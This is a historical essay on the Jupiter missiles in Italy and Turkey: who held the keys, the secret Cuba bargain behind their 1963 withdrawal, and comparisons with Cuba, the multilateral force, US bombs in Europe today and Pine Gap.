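If the locks had arrived in time, an Italian unit that seized a site and took the custodian's key would still have lacked the number needed to open them. American airmen acting on their own would also have lacked it, if a higher headquarters held it. In both cases the lock would have strengthened the American veto. But if Washington had decided to fire and Rome had refused, the Americans could have sent the number, and Italy would still have had to rely on an Italian officer refusing to turn his key.

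Wiesner described the political purpose of the lock as meeting the requirements of American control, and the programme was not intended to improve the host's control. The engineers could presumably have designed a lock that needed a separate number from each government, but Wiesner's five programmes differed only in which weapons they covered.

### Kennedy's order to the crews

On 20 October 1962, Kennedy told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, to make sure that the Americans at the Turkish Jupiter sites would not fire without Kennedy's personal authority, even if the Soviet Union attacked them in reprisal for American action against Cuba. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reconstructs their conversation on 22 October, a few hours before Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy asked whether the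 Jupiter crews had their new instructions, and Nitze replied that the Joint Chiefs considered their standing orders sufficient and objected to sending new ones.

Nitze also told Kennedy that, according to the Chiefs, existing plans called for the immediate execution of the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war", if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons. Nitze insisted that no weapon could be launched without a presidential order. Kennedy still thought that the men at the sites might mistake a limited reprisal for the start of a general attack, and he told Nitze to send the order again.

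Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had sent Norstad an urgent message that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without specific authorisation from the president. If there was an attack, nuclear or not, and anyone tried to fire the weapons, American custodians were to destroy them or make them inoperable.

The American veto looks much stronger than it did to the inspectors, because custodians inside a foreign perimeter had a good chance of ruining a warhead before anyone could use it, even if they could not be sure of keeping it. The committee had asked for this capability in its report. The custodians still had to receive the order, believe it and have enough time to act, and Kennedy clearly did not take even his own forces' obedience for granted.

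Nothing in the message, as History News Network quotes it, made a launch depend on approval from Rome or Ankara. That does not prove that the Americans would have ignored a refusal, since the order dealt with a different danger. But when control mattered most, Washington issued an explicit instruction to protect its own veto and left the hosts' vetoes to the existing agreements.

### Italy's say

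Italy had a stronger case than Turkey that its key gave it real control, because Italian crews operated the missiles. The Italian air force took over its first launch position on 11 July 1960 and the other nine between February and June 1961, according to the *History*. From then on, a launch needed Italian labour as well as an Italian key, and the crew could stop at any point in the fifteen-minute countdown. To fire over Italian objections, an American custodian would have had to replace most of the people at the site.

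The two-key system was weakest in the connection between the crew and its government, because an Italian officer's key gave Rome a veto only if he waited for Rome's decision. Both he and the American custodian received their orders through Norstad, the SACEUR, and an Italian used to obeying NATO orders might have taken Norstad's order as proof that his own government had agreed. Kennedy had thought it necessary to tell American crews explicitly whose order they must wait for. It is uncertain whether Italian crews had an equally clear order to wait for their prime minister.

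In the 1961 talks on warheads for its other forces, Italy's government sought written rights rather than relying on assumptions. It wanted the same right of consent it had for the Jupiters, and a say in how many weapons the United States stored in Italy. The American ambassador's telegram to the State Department (1961) reports the Italian argument that no sovereign state could ignore such a matter.

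American negotiators had replied that Italian officers already took part in planning at NATO headquarters and that consultation on numbers would restrict SACEUR's flexibility. The ambassador admitted that neither argument had convinced anyone. He thought the refusal had even made the Italians suspect that the United States meant to store more weapons in Italy than the country's defence required. Norstad was willing to give them an "order of magnitude" for the numbers.

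The ambassador argued for giving way partly because Italy had been so accommodating. It had let weapons in on informal arrangements. It had accepted nuclear weapons at the Aviano air base without giving even informal approval, and had never asked whether the Americans had brought any in, or how many. The Italian government could hardly have exercised a veto over these weapons without knowing what was there. It at least knew that there were 30 Jupiters, where they stood and who operated them.

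Italy's best leverage over the other weapons was its control of land and buildings. The draft agreement required Italian consent to the location of the stocks, and the ambassador warned that an uneasy government could limit their number by restricting storage space. Italy could use this power slowly, in peacetime, without anyone having to turn a key.

### Turkey's missing crews

American doubts about Turkey predated the agreement. In a 1959 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Henry Owen of the State Department's planning staff warned that the missiles would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war by firing them "in haste or error". He thought Washington would find it hard to take the missiles back if an irresponsible government came to power in Turkey.

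On 27 May 1960 the Turkish army overthrew the government that had asked for the missiles. No Jupiters had arrived yet, but the United States already had other nuclear weapons in the country, including bombs and Honest John rockets. Staff of the Joint Committee later told the State Department that Norstad had twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad denied it. He said that his staff had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known about the check at the time. He was in a better position to know than the committee's staff, but he also had good reason to play the episode down.

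The new rulers immediately announced that Turkey would stay in NATO. Criss cites the memoirs of one of them, Colonel Alparslan Türkeş, as saying that the Soviet Union offered $500 million a year if Turkey left the alliance. They did not accept the offer. On 1 June, five days after the coup, Turkey signed the technical agreement that let American airmen man the Jupiters at first. The coup therefore did not produce the hostile host that Owen had feared, though it gave Washington another reason not to hurry the handover.

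When Norstad suggested in February 1959 that Americans could stay at the sites indefinitely, he added that Turkey was obviously not ready to take full control at once. The handover was slow, but this is weak evidence that anyone slowed it on purpose, because the need to teach trainees English could explain most of the delay. According to the *History*, Turkish trainees needed six months of English in Turkey and six more at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas before they could start the technical courses, which ran longer than usual. The technical training began in June 1961 and was due to end in December 1963.

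The Turkish air force took over its first launch position on 19 October 1962, according to an American air force record cited by Criss. The first position had gone on alert in November 1961, so for more than eleven months the United States had operational nuclear missiles in Turkey without a Turkish crew on any of them. In the second half of 1962, 91% of the Jupiters in Turkey were in working order, compared with a NATO standard of 70%.

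The handover came three days before Kennedy's order and covered one of the five positions, or three of the fifteen missiles. Turkish crews may have taken over other positions before the dismantling began in April 1963, but their training programme still had eight months left then, so they probably never had all five.

Turkey's leaders do not seem to have been well prepared to use a veto. Criss writes that Prime Minister İsmet İnönü received a briefing on the missiles' liabilities, including how a decision to use them would work, just after 22 October 1962. He had been in office for almost a year. He may have already known the outline, but a government that needs the procedure explained during a crisis is badly placed to intervene in a countdown of about fifteen minutes.

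The United States would have been reluctant to fire from an ally's territory against its wishes, and one can argue that this gave Turkey a real veto. That reluctance would have mattered somewhat in a crisis lasting several days, but much less once Washington believed that Soviet missiles were on their way, which was the case the two-key arrangement existed for. Turkey's consent mattered a great deal to whether the missiles could come into the country. Once they were there, Turkey probably had a political claim to be asked before a launch, but it had no key in any practical sense until October 1962. After that it may have had one at the three missiles its own crew operated. At the other twelve, unless further handovers followed, a Turkish refusal would have worked only if Americans chose to respect it.

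## What say did Italy and Turkey have in the withdrawal of 1963?

In the spring of 1961, as ships began bringing Jupiter equipment to Izmir, President Kennedy asked his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to find out whether Turkey would give the missiles up. Rusk raised the matter with the Turkish foreign minister, Selim Sarper, on a walk after dinner in Ankara. In Rusk's recollection, which Criss quotes, Sarper objected that parliament had just approved Turkey's share of the costs, and that it would be very embarrassing to go straight back and announce that the missiles were leaving. He also said that removing them would be demoralising before Polaris submarines could take over in the Mediterranean, which would not happen until spring 1963. Kennedy agreed to wait.

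Sarper's objection was probably not decisive in blocking a withdrawal. In June, George McGhee of the State Department explained to the White House why the deployment should go ahead. His main reason was that cancelling might look weak after Khrushchev had taken a hard line at the Vienna summit earlier that month. He gave Sarper's reaction only as a supporting reason. He added that the Turkish military was unlikely to be talked out of the missiles now that General Norstad had told Sarper how important they were.

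Kennedy asked about removal again in August 1962, and Seydi reports that the State Department resisted because of Turkey's displeasure. Turkey's wishes carried weight until October, when the Cuban missile crisis gave Washington a pressing reason to override them.

### The promise to Moscow

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy told him that if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade the island and would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months". The part about Turkey had to stay secret. Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew of it at the time. Those still living did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989.

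On the same day, Kennedy instructed Raymond Hare, his ambassador in Ankara, to assure the Turkish government that the United States would make no bargain without its agreement. According to Seydi, Kennedy offered Turkey three choices. It could leave things as they were, make the nuclear weapons on its soil unusable during the crisis, or accept that they were obsolete and needed replacing. If Turkey was interested in replacements, Kennedy would send a Polaris submarine to the eastern Mediterranean at once.

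It is unclear whether Hare delivered this message. Criss writes that Ankara heard nothing from Washington except a request to support the blockade of Cuba. If Hare did deliver it, he gave Turkey an assurance that the president was breaking that same day. On 29 October the Turkish government thanked the United States for refusing to make a deal over the missiles in Turkey, and American officials again said there had been no deal.

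Kennedy had thought about asking the Turks. At a meeting on 27 October he said that Washington could not propose to withdraw the missiles but that Turkey could offer to give them up. By then it was too late, because Khrushchev had publicly demanded the trade and the Turkish government had publicly rejected it. Kennedy also feared that de Gaulle would accuse him of selling out an ally. Hare had just warned that the Turks did not understand compromise and would resent any sign that their interests "were being traded off in order to appease an enemy". Consulting the Turks would have given them a chance to refuse the offer or leak it when Kennedy thought war might be days away.

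Criss thinks Turkey might have agreed to give up the missiles if Kennedy had asked earlier. The prime minister, İsmet İnönü, had kept his country out of most of the Second World War by skilful diplomacy. Between 22 and 26 October, before the public demand, he could perhaps have offered to give up the missiles for the sake of world peace. Criss argues that the army might have welcomed the credit, since its reputation had suffered when the junta executed three elected politicians in 1961. This is hard to reconcile with the Turkish general staff's reluctance to part with the missiles the following spring, when everybody was under much less pressure. But Kennedy never asked, so nobody can be sure how Turkey would have responded.

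Italy's missiles did not come up in the conversation with Dobrynin, but they were removed largely to provide cover for the bargain over Turkey's. During the crisis, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested getting Italy to agree first, which would put "some additional pressure on Turkey". A withdrawal from both countries would also be less conspicuous than one from Turkey alone. And if Washington was going to call the Jupiter obsolete in Turkey, it could hardly justify leaving 30 of them in Italy.

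### A replacement without a second key

McNamara first approached the Italian and Turkish defence ministers, Giulio Andreotti and İlhami Sancar, at a NATO meeting in Paris in December 1962. He told them that the Jupiters were vulnerable and out of date, and proposed replacing them with Polaris submarines. Andreotti was receptive, but Sancar feared that the Turkish people and army would lose confidence in the United States and feel alone.

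On 3 January 1963, the officials in charge of the withdrawal agreed to describe it as replacing the missiles, as part of a modernisation of NATO's forces, and to avoid the word "withdrawal". McNamara wanted the removals to begin by 1 April, but the officials decided not to mention this deadline to Italy and Turkey, in case it sounded like an ultimatum or made them suspect a deal.

The modernisation story was misleading about the motive for the withdrawal, but the military case was real. Nash (1997), in *The Other Missiles of October*, reports the comparison that the Joint Chiefs of Staff used. The newer Polaris was 27% more reliable and 25% more accurate than the Jupiter, twice as likely to survive an attack without warning, and twenty times as likely to survive one with warning. However, its warhead was 65% less destructive, and the patrol plan guaranteed only one submarine, carrying sixteen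 missiles, in the Mediterranean at any time, in place of 45 Jupiters. The Joint Chiefs replied that the American force of strategic ballistic missiles was growing from 350 to about 800, and that some of the additions would cover NATO targets.

The more important difference for the hosts was control. Polaris submarines sailed in international waters with American crews, so no Italian or Turk could refuse if the United States decided to fire the missiles.

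An unsigned Italian review, summarised by the National Security Archive (2023), warned that Italy would lose the special status it had gained by accepting the Jupiters. It proposed keeping the dual-key arrangement, under which use was "subject to the consensus of both Governments", and suggested submarines with mixed American and Italian crews, perhaps with Turks as well. The review is good evidence that the Italian government believed it had a veto over the Jupiters. Andreotti told the American ambassador that a dual-key arrangement for Polaris would be the best solution, though he accepted that it was not practical in the short term.

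The Italian navy had built four launching tubes into the cruiser *Garibaldi* and hoped to put Polaris missiles in them, with the United States keeping custody of the warheads. American officials objected mainly on political grounds. A special arrangement for Italy might offend Turkey and West Germany, and it would undercut the fleet with multinational crews that Washington was then proposing to NATO. Italy had given up the idea by February.

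Turkey asked for more than Italy did and misunderstood more of what Washington was offering. Its foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, believed that joint control of the new weapon implied mixed crews, and at one stage Turkey insisted on "full Turkish crews". Hare called this misunderstanding "grotesque". The United States refused to let Turks command or man the submarines, but it offered Italian and Turkish officers a part in choosing targets at SACEUR's headquarters and offered Turkey a visit by a submarine. American planners also considered a one-day cruise for Turkish observers, who would be kept out of the communications and nuclear propulsion spaces.

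The role in targeting was a real concession, since it let the hosts argue for the targets they cared about. But they gave up an imperfect veto over launches in exchange, and an officer who helps draw up a target list months in advance cannot stop a launch.

### Kennedy and Fanfani

Italy settled quickly because its prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, met Kennedy in Washington on 16 and 17 January. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation between Aminitore Fanfani, Prime Minister of the Italian Republic* (1963) records that in their first conversation Kennedy wanted to present a single package, with Polaris replacing the Jupiters, new Sergeant missiles replacing the army's old Corporals, and a role for Italy in the multinational fleet. Fanfani replied that Italy's president and its ministers of defence and foreign affairs feared a major debate if the news came out before the spring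 elections.

Fanfani suggested that he might announce the American request, take it to his government and publish the terms later. Kennedy objected that a debate might take far too long and that even as a package the proposal would be vulnerable in parliament, because different members would oppose different parts of it. He then showed Fanfani the page on the Jupiter's inadequacy from the Joint Committee's 1961 report, which the Kennedy administration had read before it put the missiles into Turkey. Fanfani said that Italy's chief of staff had come to the same conclusion about the missile.

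Fanfani (1963) wrote in *Diary Entry of Amintore Fanfani for 16 January 1963* that the Americans were firm on the 1 April deadline, partly because they had to show Congress by then that they had cut superfluous spending. He also wrote that Kennedy and McNamara denied having negotiated with the Soviet Union over "our bases". As Fanfani recorded it, the denial may have been literally true, since the bargain with Dobrynin did not mention Italy, but it was certainly meant to mislead him. Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy (1963), told Rusk in *Memorandum to the Secretary of State* that McNamara was anxious to dispel any talk of a "nefarious Cuban bargain".

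Fanfani returned the next morning with two conditions. The submarines must not be based in Italy, and Italy must have a seat on the NATO committee that would plan the multinational fleet. Kennedy accepted both. The *Diary Entry of Aminitore Fanfani for 17 January 1963* describes him personally crossing out, in both copies of their agreement, a line about Mediterranean bases that might have suggested Italy. In the six-point *Minute of Understanding* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1963), Fanfani agreed to propose that his government eliminate the Jupiter bases by 1 April. The Italian technicians would help set up the Sergeants and, at Fanfani's suggestion, would receive any Jupiters that could be useful for peaceful space experiments. The cabinet approved the deal unanimously a week later.

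Italy influenced the terms of the withdrawal, but not the date or the decision itself. The bases clause mattered to Fanfani, who depended on Socialist votes. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was in Rome that week and found that almost everyone he talked to suspected an agreement with the Russians despite the denials, and saw the April date as a clue. President Antonio Segni told him that he had risked his political life for the Jupiters, and that McNamara was now using the same arguments about their danger that Communists and Socialists had used against him. Segni asked why nobody had told Italy earlier if the missiles were so vulnerable.

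### General Wood goes to Ankara

The Turkish government had begun preparing to give way in December. Erkin suggested to the American embassy that Washington first leak stories about changing strategy and then announce new weapons for Turkey's defence, so that his government could more easily announce the removal. By late January he was worried that Turkey seemed to be trailing behind Italy. On 23 January his government announced that the Jupiters would be removed, and Nash points out that the Turks thereby committed themselves.

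But Erkin had also told Hare that the military had the "final word". Sancar had sent McNamara a letter whose requests included nuclear weapons for Turkey's existing F-100 fighter-bombers, a third squadron of the newer F-104, and a Turkish presence on the submarines. İnönü was unwilling to withdraw the letter, but he wanted the Americans to understand that it expressed "Turkish needs and desires" and did not set conditions. Erkin put Sancar's stubbornness down to a general unease that things affecting Turkey might be happening without its knowledge, as they in fact were.

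The F-104s were Washington's main inducement. The Defense Department planned to deliver fourteen in April, ahead of schedule, by delaying deliveries to other customers; Taiwan had to wait six months longer for its own. The State Department told Hare to make clear that the timing depended on Turkey's agreement to dismantle the Jupiters. The nuclear bombs for these aircraft would arrive after the planes, because Kennedy had ordered that the bombs first be fitted with permissive action links.

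At the same time, Washington was preparing to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million. Turkish officers regarded the cut as a catastrophe. Hare thought it hard to imagine a worse moment for it, and State Department officials feared that the general staff would stall the missiles' removal in parliament or in the technical talks on dismantling.

McNamara sent Major General Robert Wood, who directed the Pentagon's military assistance programmes, to talk to the Turkish general staff from 10 to 13 March. After Wood left Washington, the State Department reversed the cut. It authorised him to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the following fiscal year, but forbade him to mention any dollar figure. Wood also accepted Turkey's choice of Izmir for the submarine's visit, over the US Navy's objections. An official travelling with him reported that the Turkish chiefs of staff had been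 "badly shaken up" but would not stall.

The record of these talks is still classified, and it is not known what Wood said about a third squadron of F-104s. On the available evidence, Turkey's resistance won it about $30 million a year in restored aid, plus aircraft that it would probably have received eventually. The missiles in Turkey were dismantled two weeks later than those in Italy, but Turkey's resistance may not have caused the delay, since the American plan had linked the Turkish date to the arrival of a second submarine.

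### The council hears about it

Hare had argued that since the missiles "came in through NATO, they should leave by same door". In principle, the North Atlantic Council, on which all the allies sat, had to approve the change, but most of its members learned of the withdrawal from the newspapers. Legere (1963) noted in *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Col. Legere, January 23* that Fanfani had contributed to the delay by asking the council not to consider the matter before 30 January, partly so that Kennedy could speak first at a press conference.

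Nash quotes White House briefing papers that recommended meeting the obligation to the council without giving it an opportunity for "divisive discussion or action". They suggested asking for its endorsement rather than its approval. The council met around 22 February and concluded that it did not need to approve a decision that was already an accomplished fact. Italy and Turkey had more influence than the council because the Americans needed their cooperation at the sites.

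### Operation Pot Pie

The US Air Force called the dismantling Pot Pie I in Italy and Pot Pie II in Turkey. Its planners considered storing the missiles, converting them into space boosters, or putting them to other military uses, but found that nobody wanted them. The retired Thor missiles alone were more than the Air Force and NASA could convert. The planners therefore decided to take the Jupiters off their launchers, separate the engines, strip out the subsystems and leave the rest "unidentifiable".

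The United States took back the warheads, their re-entry vehicles, the guidance systems and much of the mobile equipment. According to Nash, what it recovered for other uses was worth only $14 million. Italy kept some of the less sensitive equipment, part of which went to its San Marco space programme, as Fanfani had hoped. The plan also provided for Turkey to receive useful parts, but there is little evidence of what it got.

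Dismantling of the 30 missiles in Italy began on 1 April and was finished by the 23rd. The last missile in Turkey was taken down the next day, a few days before the last warhead was due to be flown out. This was almost six months after Robert Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles within four or five months.

Italian airmen helped to destroy the missiles they had spent years learning to operate. Antonio Mariani, a former non-commissioned officer in the Jupiter brigade, recalled that they did it "almost with anger and a certain sadism". The State Department told its embassies not to help photographers at the sites, because it did not want pictures that invited comparison with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. But it did not try to stop people photographing the trucks, since too much secrecy would also have attracted attention. In Turkey, the submarine *Sam Houston* provided a more favourable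 image when it arrived at Izmir on 14 April, the day before the dismantling began. One newspaper reported in a headline that the submarine that scared the Soviets was in port.

### What the hosts could refuse

The two keys gave Italy and Turkey, at best, a use veto, meaning they could refuse to let the missiles be fired. This veto did not protect them against a removal right, which is the power to withdraw a system or end its service without the other side's consent.

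The United States had no clear formal right to remove the missiles. In a draft memorandum for Kennedy in November 1962, described by Burr and Nuti, State Department officials argued against phasing out the Jupiters without the consent of Italy and Turkey. They warned that doing so would expose the United States to the charge of breaking "specific or implied agreements". Italy and Turkey also owned the missiles themselves, or were due to take ownership of them.

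But the warheads were American, so Washington could have ended the missiles' service by removing the warheads, without taking anything that belonged to its hosts. Senator Richard Russell, who opposed the withdrawal, suggested secretly replacing the warheads with dummies and leaving the missiles in place to preserve the appearance of a deterrent. Host troops could have obstructed the convoys, but there is no sign that either government considered it. Doing so would have left them with unarmed missiles and infuriated the United States, which supplied them with aid.

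Italy and Turkey had power mainly over how quickly the missiles left and what they received in return. The United States wanted a quiet withdrawal with both governments' public agreement, because an open quarrel would have drawn attention to its secret bargain with the Soviet Union. It therefore accepted Italy's conditions and gave Turkey aid. Turkey could probably have got more by waiting as the deadline approached, had it known that Kennedy had promised Khrushchev a date. The secrecy kept both allies from objecting to the decision and from demanding as much as they could have for their cooperation.

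### A tidy job

McGeorge Bundy called the withdrawal "a very tidy job". Nash agrees that it was tidy but "not exactly clean". In his account, the hosts gained conventional and dual-purpose weapons that they might not otherwise have received. They also got rid of missiles that would have attracted a Soviet attack, and each freed more than two thousand skilled technicians for other work. But the administration traded away part of its allies' security for its own and deceived them about it. Nash allows that this may have been a small sacrifice to avoid a nuclear war, and it is hard to disagree. The hosts' gains were compensation for a decision that Washington had already made, so they do not show that the hosts had a say in it.

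Air Force leaders thought the United States had given up too much. They had worked on the deployment for years, and construction in Turkey had finished only in December 1962. General Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff, said that they had objected in vain, and General Disosway, who had negotiated the Italian deployment, later complained that "we gave away everything". They suspected a deal with Khrushchev but had not been party to it either. McNamara told even John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal, not to ask why he was getting the job, and McNaughton later insisted that the removal had nothing to do with Cuba.

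Criss puts more weight on the lasting damage, arguing that Kennedy's failure to confide in İnönü mattered more than the trade itself. In the mid-1960s a rumour of the bargain spread in Turkey, presumably from the Soviet embassy. The left believed it and concluded that the Americans would again bargain without consulting Turkey, while the right denied it and was embarrassed. In Italy, by contrast, the removal of the missiles made it easier for Christian Democrats and Socialists to agree.

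İnönü told parliament in January 1970 that the Americans had said they were removing the missiles because they were outmoded, and that Turkey had later learned of a deal with the Soviet Union. He concluded that Turkish governments should not let the Americans drag them into an unwanted crisis. Seydi finds this rather emotional, since successive Turkish governments had insisted on keeping missiles that they had good reason to know were obsolete. That is a fair criticism of their judgment in accepting the Jupiters, but it does not address İnönü's complaint that the Americans hid the deal from Turkey.

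The effect of the Jupiters on Turkish foreign policy is hard to separate from that of the quarrel over Cyprus. In 1964 President Johnson warned İnönü that NATO might not defend Turkey if intervention on the island provoked a Soviet attack. Seydi attributes Turkey's turn towards a more independent foreign policy mainly to Cyprus, and Criss also treats the missiles as one of several causes. By 1970 the Turkish government had announced the end of the 1954 agreement that governed American military facilities in the country. Criss writes that from then on Turkey made the use of its NATO bases conditional on its own political will.

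## How have other arrangements on foreign soil divided control?

Cuba, which hosted the other missiles in Kennedy's bargain, had even less control over them than Italy or Turkey had over the Jupiters. Three more arrangements are worth comparing with the Jupiters: a proposed NATO fleet that never went into service, the American nuclear bombs now stored in Europe, and a satellite station in the Australian desert.

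### Cuba had no key

Khrushchev sent Cuba long-range missiles that could reach American cities, and shorter-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. As far as the National Security Archive (2013) can establish, Soviet commanders on the island could not fire the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow. They could physically fire the shorter-range weapons, but historians still argue about whether they had permission. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said the defence minister had orally permitted their use if the Americans landed, but the minister never signed the draft order. On 27 October 1962 Moscow forbade any use without its approval. Kennedy had sent his Jupiter crews a similar order five days earlier, apparently for a similar reason.

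No Cuban had a part in controlling the Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to the National Security Archive (2012), Fidel Castro at first objected to the deployment because it would make him look like a Soviet puppet, but he agreed after the Soviets persuaded him that the missiles would help the whole socialist camp. Khrushchev later agreed to withdraw them without consulting or telling Castro.

Castro still expected to keep the shorter-range weapons, which the Americans did not know about. In November the Soviet deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan, promised him in Havana that Soviet specialists would train Cubans to take over everything that remained. Taken literally, the promise included 98 nuclear warheads. Washington never offered Italy or Turkey anything comparable. But Castro then ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft, and on 20 November he told his representative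 at the United Nations to mention the warheads as leverage. Mikoyan decided that Moscow could not control Cuba and that leaving it nuclear weapons would be reckless. On 22 November he told Castro that a Soviet law prohibited transferring them to other countries, and Castro asked when Moscow was going to repeal it. The Soviet Union had no such law, although the United States did.

The last warheads left on 1 December, 59 days after the first had arrived. Castro did not try to stop them, and a draft Cuban declaration in the US State Department's *Telegram 2104 from USUN, December 4* states that Cuba had not obstructed the withdrawal. But he kept foreign inspectors out. He had told Khrushchev by letter that Cuba opposed any inspection of its territory, and he refused again when Mikoyan pressed him, so the Americans had to check the departing missiles at sea. Cuba could still decide who else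 entered the country, even though it had no say over what the Soviet Union did with the weapons.

### A fleet with too many keys

The multinational fleet that Fanfani wanted to help plan was an American attempt to share nuclear weapons without giving any ally a weapon of its own. The plan for this multilateral force called for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The participating countries would have owned the ships jointly, and each crew would have come from at least three of them, so that no single government could order a ship home. The fleet would have had no host state, which was part of its appeal after the Jupiters.

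An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew from several allied navies in 1964 and 1965, and the experiment went reasonably well. Agreeing on who could fire was much harder, because Washington insisted on keeping a veto and the larger allies wanted a real share in the decision.

Each extra veto makes it less likely that a justified launch will be approved in time. If each government would independently approve one in time 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, two governments would both do so 81% of the time. All eight countries that took part in planning the fleet would do so only 43% of the time. A veto over the fleet would have given an ally little control anyway, because the United States could fire hundreds of other missiles without asking.

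France refused to take part. Britain's new Labour government proposed a different force in late 1964, made up largely of national units. West Germany was the only major ally that really wanted the fleet, which made others more nervous about it. The Soviet Union objected that the plan would bring West Germans closer to controlling nuclear weapons, and this complicated the talks on a treaty against the spread of such weapons. In December 1964 President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and the plan faded away. The allies instead got the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO dates to 1966, where they could discuss nuclear policy without owning anything together.

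### American bombs in Europe today

NATO states, on a page updated in May 2026, that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its nuclear weapons in Europe. The principle goes back to the stockpile plan of December 1957. Under that plan, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the United States would keep custody of the weapons and only the president could authorise their use.

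Outside estimates put the number of bombs today at about 125 to 130. American airmen guard them in vaults beneath aircraft shelters, and nobody can arm them without codes that Americans hold. In a war, Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots would carry some of them. Keeping the bombs apart from the aircraft is close to the second of the Joint Committee's six alternatives from 1961. Host soldiers who overran an air base today would have to break into the vaults, and unlike soldiers at a Jupiter site, they would still lack the codes.

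A host government can refuse to take part in a nuclear strike by grounding its pilots, but that stops only the bombs meant for its own aircraft. This would work at Ghedi, in northern Italy, where the aircraft are Italian. At Aviano the aircraft are American, so an Italian refusal would be only a diplomatic protest, as a Turkish refusal would have been at most of the Jupiter sites in Turkey. Incirlik, in Turkey, holds an estimated 20 to 30 bombs, but Turkey has no aircraft assigned to carry them.

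NATO also maintains that its members keep political control of every aspect of nuclear deterrence at all times. This claim is hard to reconcile with absolute American control unless "political control" refers mainly to policy. Every member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, which deals with planning, exercises and where forces are placed, and NATO has described the group's approval as a condition of any nuclear mission under its command. Formally, that gives every government in the group a veto, but the veto would not bind an American president who used American aircraft outside NATO's command.

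The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954, so the general arrangement has lasted more than seventy years, although NATO has cut its land-based stockpile by over 90% from its peak. American weapons left Canada in 1984 and Greece in 2001. Every few decades, when their aircraft wear out, the hosts must also choose whether to keep their nuclear role. Germany's Tornados were ageing, and in 2022 it decided to buy 35 American F-35s to continue the role.

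### Pine Gap

The Joint Defence Facility Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, controls American satellites that intercept communications and signals from missile tests and radars. It also receives warnings of missile launches. It has no weapons, but its intelligence can help American forces find targets. The agreement that set it up dates from December 1966.

Australian governments describe their control over it as "full knowledge and concurrence". Marles (2023) explained both terms to parliament as defence minister in *Securing Australia's Sovereignty*. Full knowledge means Australia understands in detail any capability or activity on its territory. Concurrence means Australia approves of a capability being there, for purposes both countries have agreed on. It does not necessarily mean Australia approves each task.

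An earlier defence minister, Christopher Pyne, described the procedure in a speech published as Pyne Online's *Ministerial Statement* (2019). The United States must consult Australia about any new purpose or significant change to an existing one. It must also announce new equipment early enough for Australia to confirm that the equipment fits the agreed purposes. Australia can withdraw its agreement.

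Italy's consent to a launch covered a single act. Australia approves a type of work in advance and then lets it proceed, which is probably the only practical way for a government to consent to the work of a station that operates around the clock.

Australians also work inside the base. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *An Agreement to extend the period of operation* (1999) reports what Desmond Ball, an academic who had studied the base for years, told a parliamentary inquiry about their role. He said they helped to keep the satellites in position, process the signals and analyse them. Since 1980 an Australian had also chaired the committee that met every morning to decide where the listening antennas would point for the next 24 hours. A government statement in PM Transcripts argues that because Australians are so integrated into operations and management, their government can be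 sure it knows about every aspect of the work.

Critics think the government exaggerates Australia's role at Pine Gap. In *THE MYTH OF A 'JOINT' PINE GAP* (Declassified Australia, 2026), Peter Cronau points out that the facility's chief is always an American, with an Australian deputy since 1988, and that the United States controls the satellites and the collection software. Marles told parliament that half the staff were Australian, but many of those Australians cook, clean, do maintenance or guard the site. Cronau estimates from 2015 research that about 180 people do operational work, 50 of them Australian government staff. Although they are a clear minority, 50 people can learn a great deal about what a facility is doing.

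Cronau also emphasizes a leaked American document that refers to Australia's "full knowledge and compliance", which may be only a careless paraphrase. His stronger evidence is that the United States put Pine Gap on nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and nobody told the Australian prime minister, Gough Whitlam. Australians now chair the morning committee and hold the deputy's post, which they did not do then, so the Australian government would probably hear about such an alert today, but that would not give it the power to stop the alert.

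Few Australians have full knowledge of the base. When the treaties committee reviewed a ten-year extension of the agreement, two successive defence ministers refused to let its members visit, and the committee complained that officials had told it less than it could have found in a public library. A committee of the US House of Representatives had visited twice in 1997. The Australian committee still found no reason to object to the base.

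The New Daily's *The spy base we're not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (2026) reports that defence experts think intelligence from Pine Gap is probably supporting American strikes on Iran, and that the government refuses to discuss how the intelligence is used. Marles had assured parliament that only the Australian government could decide to use Australian territory in an armed conflict. If the experts are right, the government has either made that decision without announcing it or considers the strikes covered by purposes it had already approved. The second possibility would illustrate the main weakness of approving purposes instead of individual acts, which is that a broad enough purpose will cover almost any act.

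Australia still owns the land and can end the agreement. Under the terms agreed in 1998, either government could give notice after seven years, and the agreement would end three years after that notice. The notice period under the Thor agreement was six months. Three years is long enough for the United States to prepare another site or wait for a friendlier government in Canberra.

### Turkey closes the bases

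Turkey used its control of territory more forcefully than Australia has. In 1969 Turkey and the United States replaced their 1954 defence agreement with a new one. In February 1975 Congress stopped military aid to Turkey because Turkish forces had used American weapons in the July 1974 invasion of Cyprus. Turkey responded that summer by suspending the 1969 agreement and closing American bases, including stations that monitored Soviet missile tests. It left Incirlik open for NATO purposes.

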